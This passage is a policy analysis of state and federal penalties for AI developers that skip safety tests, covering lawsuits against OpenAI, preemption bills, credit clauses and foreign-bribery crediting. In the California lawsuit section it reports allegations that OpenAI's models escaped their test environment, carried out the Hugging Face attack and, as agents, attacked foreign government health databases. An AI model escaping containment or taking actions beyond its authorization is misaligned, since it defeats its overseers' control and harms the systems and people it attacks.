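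The eight attorneys general coordinated their suits but filed each one separately, in a state court and under that state's consumer-protection law. Each state can therefore win its own penalty, and a judge in Iowa does not have to subtract what a judge in Kansas awards. The states also want court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands go beyond consumer protection and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, but the headline of Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that they also raise the hacking problem.

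*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, while California, New York and Illinois have Democratic ones. The same report says 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over harm to young people. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement covering the claims of nearly every state. So almost all states will pursue a technology company over an injury to children that voters can easily understand, but they haven't yet done so over a failure of safety testing.

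### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16 in the first state case centered on the Hugging Face incident. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape, and missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. It says that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by the company's agents, including on foreign government databases containing health information. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies after assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

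That last allegation resembles a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. But the complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the unfair competition law from the surgical mesh case, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The other is public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public. The nuisance claim lets California ask for abatement, an order to remove the danger.

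*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. In the running example, this remedy would take back the $200 million that the developer saved. But if the state had only a 25% chance of discovering the lapse and winning, the developer would expect to lose $50 million and keep $150 million.

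OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A court could treat that as a reason for leniency. Deterrence depends more on whether other developers expect to be next, as the paper mills apparently did when a regulator fined one of their neighbors.

If California wins an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, people in every state will benefit, because the company can't make a model safer for Californians alone. New York and Illinois would then have less to gain from bringing their own cases. Their frontier AI laws couldn't have applied to the July incident anyway, because the penalties don't take effect until January 2027.

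### What participation probability the record supports

Based on the events of 2026, the estimated chance that another state will act varies widely depending on what counts as acting. If the nine other states in the example behaved like the country as a whole, the discounted-penalty formula would give these results.

| What counts as acting | States | Share of all states | Penalty each state would need |
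|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding answers or suing over the Hugging Face incident | 16 | 32% | $206 million |
| Suing OpenAI over any safety issue | 10 | 20% | $286 million |
| Having a frontier AI law | 3 | 6% | $519 million |
| Suing mainly over the Hugging Face incident | 1 | 2% | $678 million |
| Collecting a penalty under a frontier AI law | None known | 0% | $800 million |

The lower rows are more relevant to a legislature, because a letter takes a state almost no effort and does not directly cost the developer anything. The formula also assumes that every state that acts charges the same large penalty, and no state has a frontier safety penalty close to these amounts. A state that charged $678 million because of the one suit in California would be assuming that California could collect $678 million too.

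These counts cover one year and mostly one company. Of the three frontier laws, only California's had penalties in force during 2026, and an attorney general may need several years to finish a large case. More states could also sue over the July incident. The estimate should rise if New York and Illinois start to enforce their laws in 2027, or if California wins. For now, a state has very little evidence for assuming a 50% chance that each of its neighbors will penalize a skipped test.

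If a state penalized a developer for lying to the public about its safety tests, it could reasonably expect some other states to do the same. Every state has a consumer-protection act, and ten states have sued OpenAI under laws that forbid deception or unfair practices.

### Federal pressure on individual states

Even these estimates could be too high if the federal government persuades states to stop. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, tries to do this through lawsuits and the threat of withholding grants. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The litigation task force it created has to convince a court that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal rules, and the threat works only on states that need the money more than they want the law. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national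 disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The pork case weakens one of the task force's likely arguments, because the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely for affecting business in other states. But the task force needs only a few victories to have a wide effect, because the states have copied from one another. The three frontier laws share many definitions and duties, so a ruling against one would give developers a ready argument against the others.

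The threats have not stopped new laws so far. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following summer. But both are large, wealthy states with Democratic governors. A smaller state that depends on federal broadband money may respond differently, and if California, New York and Illinois lowered their penalties, penalties in states like that would have to make up much of the total.

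### Bills that would replace state laws

Congress can go much further than the president, because a valid federal statute can expressly override state laws. Congress has been reluctant to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after forty attorneys general had urged Congress to reject the freeze.

The bills of 2026 offer more in exchange for blocking state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the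 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors say in their summary that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors revised the bill in November. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but Stan notes that it would give developers a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

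Another group of House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, not a finished bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States won't know which of their penalties would survive until they see the exact wording of any bill, because a few words can make a large difference.

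The phrase "targeting the development of AI models," for example, would almost certainly cover SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, but probably not an ordinary law against deceiving consumers, so the eight October suits could mostly continue. California's suit is harder to classify because the state relies on general laws but is using them to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. OpenAI could argue that the freeze forbids this.

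A three-year freeze passed in early 2027 would begin just as New York's and Illinois's penalties took effect and would cover the start of Illinois's audit duty in 2028. If the developer in the example released a model every six months, it would make six releases during the freeze. Skipping the tests for all six would save it $1.2 billion and cause $3.6 billion in expected harm. Whether it skipped them would depend on the federal penalty that replaced the state ones.

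### One federal penalty or a federal minimum

There is a good case for a single federal penalty. The federal government can base a penalty on the harm to the whole country and everything the developer saved, without punishing conduct outside its territory. Avoiding such punishment is the main legal difficulty for a state. With a 25% chance of success, the federal government could deter the developer with one $800 million penalty. Careful developers would risk a wrongful penalty from one government instead of ten. A developer could also report an incident to one authority without worrying about how forty-nine others would react. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation was the better approach and that he did not regret his position.

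This assumes that Congress sets the penalty high enough and that federal officials collect it. If Congress copied the states' $1 million cap and displaced their laws, the developer would face an expected penalty of $250,000 and no state could add to it. An administration that wanted to help AI companies grow could also choose not to enforce the penalty. States that want federal law to be a minimum argue that they should be able to go beyond it and to act when federal officials do not.

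Suppose Congress set the penalty at $500 million, with a 25% chance of collecting it. The developer would expect to pay $125 million and would still gain $75 million by skipping the tests. One state with the same chance of collecting could close that gap with a $300 million penalty if the federal law were only a minimum, but not if it displaced state penalties.

A federal minimum also lets a second government catch what the first one misses. If federal and state investigators each had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 44% of the time. The drawback is that developers would again face several penalties for one failure. This matters more when the federal penalty is already large enough to deter by itself, but very little while there is no federal penalty for frontier safety failures. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, does not expect a national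 law until at least early 2027.

### How each threat affects the choice of penalty

Full preemption would prevent a state from collecting any penalty, while pressure that stops only some states would leave the rest to deter the developer on their own. The table compares ten states that each charge $80 million with a group in which one state charges $800 million and the other nine charge $80 million. Each state that acts has a 25% chance of success, and the developer saves $200 million by skipping the tests.

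| What happens | Expected penalties if all charge $80 million | Expected penalties if one state charges $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states act | $200 million | $380 million |
| Seven of the other nine drop out | $60 million | $240 million |
| All of the other nine drop out | $20 million | $200 million |
| Congress cancels every state penalty | $0 | $0 |

The discounted penalties work only in the first row. The large penalty works in the first three rows, although the total in the first row is almost twice what is needed. A legislature worried about the executive order therefore has a reason to set a higher penalty, while one worried only about Congress has to focus on the wording of the federal bill.

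The risk of preemption matters to a developer that has to decide before it knows what Congress will do. Suppose the developer sees a 40% chance that Congress will end the state's power to enforce its law before the state can finish its case. The chance of paying an $800 million penalty then falls from 25% to 15%, and the expected cost falls from $200 million to $120 million. The state would need a penalty of about $1.33 billion to restore the deterrent. A penalty that large would be hard to pass and might also persuade more members of Congress to side with the developers.

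A more modest solution is for Congress to let states finish cases about violations that happened before the federal law took effect. The June draft would have barred states from enforcing existing laws as well as making new ones, so a state that wants this protection would have to ask for it explicitly.

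## Penalty rules that adjust to what other states do

A legislature can avoid guessing how many other states will act by setting a high maximum penalty and adding a credit clause, which requires its courts to deduct whatever the developer has already paid other governments for the same failure. The discount then depends on what other states have collected by the time a court sets the penalty.

### A high maximum with a credit clause

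The clause needs a target as well as a deduction. In the example, it could direct the court to set the penalty so that the developer pays all governments a total of $800 million for the failure. If no other state has collected anything, the state collects the full $800 million. If two others have each collected $80 million, it collects $640 million. If nine have, it collects $80 million.

If the state wins, the developer pays at least $800 million in total. The state has a 25% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay at least $200 million no matter how few other states act, and it gains nothing by skipping the tests. It also can't profit from knowing in advance which states will stay out.

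The clause limits the total less effectively when states investigate separately. Suppose nine other states each have an $80 million penalty. The developer expects to pay $200 million if all ten cases depend on the same evidence, but $335 million if the cases are separate, because other states may then win when this state loses. Without the credit, it would expect to pay $380 million.

If all ten states had $800 million maximums, credit clauses would cut the developer's maximum total penalty from $8 billion to $800 million. Its expected cost would fall from $2 billion to $200 million if the cases succeeded or failed together, and to $755 million if their outcomes were independent. For a careful developer with a 2% risk of a mistaken penalty in each state, the expected loss would fall from $160 million to $16 million if every state made the same mistake, but only to $146 million if the states'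 mistakes were independent. Credit clauses therefore protect careful developers mainly against errors that states share, such as misreading a vague promise in the same way.

These rules also reduce the penalties a developer risks by reporting an incident honestly. If its report led all ten states to discover the skipped tests, the developer would owe $800 million instead of $8 billion. States would still need a separate discount for developers that report themselves.

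### Crediting in foreign-bribery cases

Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), American prosecutors use a similar calculation against companies that bribe foreign officials, an offense that several countries can often punish. The US Department of Justice sets a penalty for the whole offense, then counts part of it as paid when the company pays another government (Brewster 2025, *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*). In 2017 it set a penalty of $422.2 million for Keppel Offshore & Marine, a Singaporean company that had bribed Brazil's state oil company for a decade. Brazil received half of the money, and Singapore and the United States received a quarter each.

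In 2018 the Department of Justice turned this practice into a policy against "piling on". Its *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* tells prosecutors to try to account for what a company pays federal, state, local or foreign authorities for the same misconduct. They can weigh this against how egregious the misconduct was, whether coordination would cause delay, and how promptly the company disclosed it. A company can ask for a deduction but has no right to one. A credit clause in a statute would create that right, so legislators would have to settle in advance many questions that prosecutors now decide case by case.

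The department can share penalty money with its foreign partners because it can threaten much larger penalties than most of them can. Brewster finds that this threat lets the department control the terms even when it keeps little of the money. A state that had already lowered its maximum penalty to $80 million would have less leverage.

Joint FCPA settlements have carried higher penalties on average than cases the United States resolved alone, so crediting has not obviously made enforcement lenient. Brewster cautions that the joint cases may have involved worse bribery. A better test is hard to design because researchers usually learn of misconduct and enforcement only when a case ends in a formal sanction (Davis 2018, *Multijurisdictional Enforcement Games*).

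### When the state collects first

A simple credit clause works only if the state with the clause collects last. If that state collects $800 million first and nine others then collect $80 million each, the total reaches $1.52 billion, the same as with no clause. The state could promise to refund whatever the developer later pays elsewhere. But the attorney general who proved the case might then have to return $720 million, and could avoid this by withholding the evidence from other states.

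Bribery settlements have allowed limited credit for later payments to other authorities. When the German software company SAP settled over bribes in South Africa, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, offset about $60 million for payments "made or to be made" there, according to Davis Polk's *SAP resolves FCPA case for $220 million*. The Justice Department memo *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025) says that a company receiving credit will typically have to pay the other authority within a year. The department can also cap the credit. In May 2022 it agreed to credit the commodities company Glencore for up to $136.2 million in British penalties. That November, British authorities imposed more than $400 million, so Glencore received no American credit for over $260 million of it.

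A company may get no credit for penalties from governments that join late. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht bribed officials in about a dozen countries, but only Brazil, Switzerland and the United States took part in its 2016 settlement. Brewster notes that the U.S. Justice Department gave no credit for penalties that other countries pursued later.

If every state had a credit clause and an $800 million maximum, the first state to win would collect all the money. That would make states less tempted to wait for others to enforce, but it could also lead them to rush weak cases to court. A one-year refund period with fixed shares would take longer to draft but would be easier for states to accept.

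### Settlements made to earn credit

A developer may look for a friendly state to settle in. This does little harm if the clause counts only cash, because each dollar the developer pays there reduces what it owes here by a dollar. But suppose the friendly state announces a $400 million settlement and accepts $80 million in cash and the rest in AI services that cost the developer $40 million to provide. If the second state credits the announced figure, it collects only the remaining $400 million, and the developer's total cost is $520 million. With a 25% chance of having to pay, the developer's expected cost is $130 million, which leaves it with $70 million of its saving.

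Announced penalties in bribery cases have often exceeded what companies paid. Brewster lists a penalty of about $2.64 billion for Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, which had to pay only $853 million because the SEC forgave the rest. A credit can also exceed the punitive payment made abroad. OUTA (2024), a South African civil society group, published prosecutors' figures showing that SAP's punitive payment in South Africa was 750 million rand, while the corresponding American credit was $55.1 million, or 1.03 billion rand. SAP had also paid 1.49 billion rand in restitution, so the credit was still less than its total payments in South Africa. A credit clause therefore needs to specify whether restitution counts.

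The Justice Department tries to discourage companies from seeking out lenient governments. Under Galeotti's memo, a company must ask for a coordinated settlement and disclose the other government's investigation well before settling with that government. A state could adopt the same condition and refuse credit to a developer that disclosed another state's investigation only after settling it.

### Which payments concern the same failure

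Suppose New York has collected $300 million from a developer for lying about its safety tests, and another state then sues the developer for skipping those tests. If the second state treats lying about the tests and skipping them as different conduct, the penalties total $1.1 billion. But the developer saved money only once, so a clause meant to remove its gain should give credit for New York's penalty.

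A definition can also be too broad. If the developer skips the tests for four releases, it saves $800 million. A clause that treats all four as one course of conduct and caps penalties at $800 million would cost the developer an expected $200 million, a quarter of what it saved. The safest wording ties the credit to the saving by counting only penalties for not running the same tests on the same model, whichever law the other state used.

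Some states already have credit clauses for punitive damages. Missouri's, as published by FindLaw, lets a company ask the court to deduct punitive damages it has already paid for the same conduct in any state or federal court. The company must prove that it qualifies. It loses the credit if it unreasonably continued the conduct after learning of the danger.

Florida's law, in FindLaw's version, generally bars a second punitive award for the same course of conduct. A judge can allow one only on clear and convincing evidence that the earlier awards were too small to punish the company, and the court must then deduct those awards from the new one. The definition of "same course of conduct" covers failures to warn of the same hazards in "similar units of a product", a phrase that a developer might apply to a whole family of models. In *Sommers vs. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Logue, 2024), a Florida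 appeals court upheld the use of this bar against a smoker's estate seeking punitive damages.

Missouri's approach suits AI penalties better. Under a bar like Florida's, an $80 million penalty in one state could block the next state from adding $720 million, unless that state first convinced a judge that $80 million was too little.

### Leaving the work to one state

A credit clause changes other states' incentives to bring cases. If they know that one state will top up the total to $800 million, their own cases add less deterrence, and they can save the cost of an investigation. But states that want revenue have more reason to act. The developer doesn't care who receives money it will have to pay anyway, so it has every reason to settle quickly with a state that asks for $80 million. That settlement reduces the topping-up state's share by $80 million.

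One state does most of the investigating. Suppose nine other states have each collected $80 million, and a case that costs the investigating state $10 million gives it a 25% chance of collecting another $80 million. The expected return of $20 million still covers the cost. But if a tenth other state has also collected $80 million, the investigating state can win nothing. A clause could protect the incentive to investigate by letting the state recover its costs before it credits the developer for penalties paid to other states.

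Governments can come to rely heavily on a single enforcer. Brewster describes two decades in which most governments left the policing of foreign bribery largely to the United States. An early study by Kaczmarek and Newman found that countries enforced their own laws more often when the United States was active. Acorn and Allen, using more data, later found that joint prosecutions did not lead other countries to enforce more, so cooperation on individual cases had not made those countries reliable substitutes for the United States.

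The risk became obvious in February 2025, when President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in FCPA enforcement. Fourteen Democratic senators later pointed to a drop in enforcement that year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026), although cases had resumed by then. The same newsletter reports that Dutch authorities stood aside completely in the Glencore case, declining to pursue the company over bribery in the Democratic Republic of Congo because Switzerland had already ordered it to pay more than $152 million.

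Federal prosecutors may also give less credit for state penalties than they once did. Under Galeotti's memo, they generally should not reduce a criminal fine that would support crime victims to account for a penalty paid into a state's general treasury. The 2018 policy remains in force, but WilmerHale's *New Internal DOJ Guidance on Compensating Victims and Coordinating Corporate Penalties* (2025) notes that the memo does not explain how to balance its guidance with that policy. A state credit clause can limit only that state's penalty, so the developer could still pay more than $800 million if federal prosecutors acted afterwards and refused to give credit.

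### Europe's rules on overlapping fines

American law generally allows separate governments to punish the same conduct. EU law restricts double punishment, including through large administrative fines, and a case involving the postal company bpost shows what the restriction requires. In July 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discounts the regulator considered discriminatory. In December 2012 the country's competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million over the same discount scheme, after taking the first fine into account.

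In *bpost SA v Autorité belge de la concurrence* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a second fine on several conditions. Clear rules must let a company predict that two authorities may punish the same conduct and that they will coordinate. The authorities must coordinate closely enough, act within a short time of each other, and keep the total penalty in proportion to the offense. The court thought the 17 months between the two decisions was probably short enough for a complex investigation, but it left the Belgian court to decide whether the case met every condition.

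The second law must also serve a different aim from the first. Postal regulation, for example, opens the mail market, while competition law stops dominant companies from abusing their position. Ten identical AI laws would have trouble passing that test if they all protected the same people from the same risk. Governments can avoid the problem by punishing separate territorial effects. In a related case about the sugar company Nordzucker, the court let a second country act if the first country's decision had not rested on effects in the second's territory, according to Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *CJEU clarifies "non bis in idem" in competition law*. States that penalize only harm to their own residents would fit this rule well, but states that take the developer's whole gain would not.

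Simple credit clauses also leave a gap when the credited penalty is later cancelled, as happened in the bpost case. In 2016 a Belgian court annulled the €2.3 million fine, although the competition authority had already taken it into account. A state that gives an $80 million credit should be able to collect that sum if another court later cancels the penalty it credited. The dispute was also slow. The EU court ruled more than ten years after the first fine, and the case then had to go back to Belgium.

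EU data-protection law tries to avoid duplicate cases by giving the lead to one national authority, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European office. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, other affected authorities can object, and a board of all the national authorities settles disputes with binding decisions. Ireland's authority leads many of the largest cases because companies such as Meta have their European headquarters there.

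The power to overrule the lead authority has led to much larger fines in some cases. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million. After other authorities objected, the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. Ireland later proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but the board required one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion in 2023. Each case took about two years and nine months from the start of the investigation. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines meant to speed up such cases.

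These two prominent cases don't show how often a lead authority asks for too little, but American states would have good reason to worry about it. California would lead in many AI cases, and it would lose more than other states if a developer moved away. A lead-state system without a board that could raise the penalty might replace several small penalties with one small penalty.

### Rules that wait for other states

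A legislature could make its penalty rise if other states fail to act. The statute might set an $80 million maximum that becomes $800 million if other states have collected too little within two years of the state's formal notice to the developer. It would have to state both amounts in advance to give the developer fair warning. The trigger should be the total other states have collected, which makes the rule a credit clause with a waiting period. If the trigger were only whether another state had sued, one token lawsuit could keep the maximum at $80 million.

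The wait weakens the deterrent, as delay did in DuPont's case. At the same 10% discount rate, a two-year wait reduces the expected cost of an $800 million penalty to $165 million, so the later maximum would have to be $968 million to offset the delay.

Other laws take effect only once enough states have joined. For example, an $80 million penalty could begin once ten states have enacted it. Such a rule reassures legislators that they won't drive developers away by acting alone, but the penalty is zero until the tenth state joins. The wait can vary widely. A compact on state taxes took effect in 1967 once seven states had adopted it. States began joining a compact to elect the president by national popular vote in 2007, and it still had not reached its threshold in 2026. Even after ten states pass an AI law, ten attorneys general have to enforce it. A safer version would start with an $800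 million penalty and credit the developer as other states collected their shares.

An interstate compact is a binding agreement that each member state enacts as law. States could use one to create a joint investigator, impose a single $800 million penalty and divide the money by a fixed formula. The ten states could share the cost of one $10 million investigation instead of paying for ten. This would solve most disputes among members about timing and whether their penalties punish the same conduct, but states outside the compact could still add their own penalties.

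Compacts take time to negotiate, and members may be free to leave. The Constitution also requires Congress to approve some compacts, though the Supreme Court has allowed others to operate without approval. If all ten states had to join, a developer could block the compact by defeating it in just one legislature. A compact that begins with three states and an $800 million penalty would be harder to block this way.

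### Remedies that need no other state

A maximum penalty based on revenue grows with the company and doesn't depend on what other states do. If a state copied the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. A 1.6% maximum would be enough to reach $800 million. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company saves by breaking a rule. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% is only $15 million, so the statute would also need a minimum or an alternative based on what the company saved. If ten states each charged 3% of the same worldwide revenue, the total could reach 30%, so the rule works better with a credit clause. Using worldwide revenue would also raise the constitutional questions about punishing conduct elsewhere.

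Surrender of profits works better than a fine when there are several enforcers, because a company can give up the same gain only once. Under the statute, the developer would have to pay whatever it saved or earned through the violation. If one state took the $200 million, another could not take it again. Governments already coordinate this remedy. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute Balt, a medical device company, which surrendered about $1.2 million in profits from bribes to a French hospital doctor. Morrison Foerster reports that France deducted that payment from its own fine, leaving about €1.8 million to pay.

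Because companies often escape punishment, the state would have to add a penalty of three times the saving to reach $800 million. Its courts would also have to estimate the saving, which the developer has reason to understate.

A single state's court order can protect the whole country. It could forbid the developer to release a model until an independent auditor confirms that the promised tests are complete. Further orders from other states would add little and could conflict if they required different tests.

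An order does less to deter the first violation than later ones. If the developer has a 25% chance of having to run the tests later at the same cost, its expected loss is $50 million, plus the cost of any delay, and it might still take the risk. California is seeking both an order and surrendered profits from OpenAI, so if the state wins, the case could test how well the two remedies work together.

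If states fail to coordinate, a high maximum penalty with a credit clause still works, as does surrender of profits with a penalty added. A maximum based on revenue works if it is large enough to cover what the developer saved by not complying. A court order works once the state has discovered the lapse, and a penalty that rises after a deadline works only once the deadline has passed. A law that requires ten states to join before it takes effect doesn't work until they do.

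### The fixed and credited penalties compared

The table gives the developer's expected penalties when one state chooses among the three rules and every other state that acts charges $80 million. Each state has a 25% chance of success, and the credited state collects last or refunds later payments. Skipping the tests saves the developer $200 million.

| Penalty in the state choosing the rule | One state acts | Three states act | Ten states act |
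|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discounted, $80 million | $20 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| Fixed stand-alone, $800 million | $200 million | $240 million | $380 million |
| Credited up to $800 million, if the cases succeed or fail together | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Credited up to $800 million, if the cases are separate | $200 million | $230 million | $335 million |

The credited penalty, unlike the discounted one, removes the developer's profit in every column. When ten states act, the developer also expects to pay between $45 million and $180 million less under it than under the stand-alone penalty. Both large penalties still depend on enforcement by the state that sets them. If that state's attorney general never sued and the nine others did, the developer would expect to pay $180 million under any of these rules and would keep $20 million by skipping the tests.
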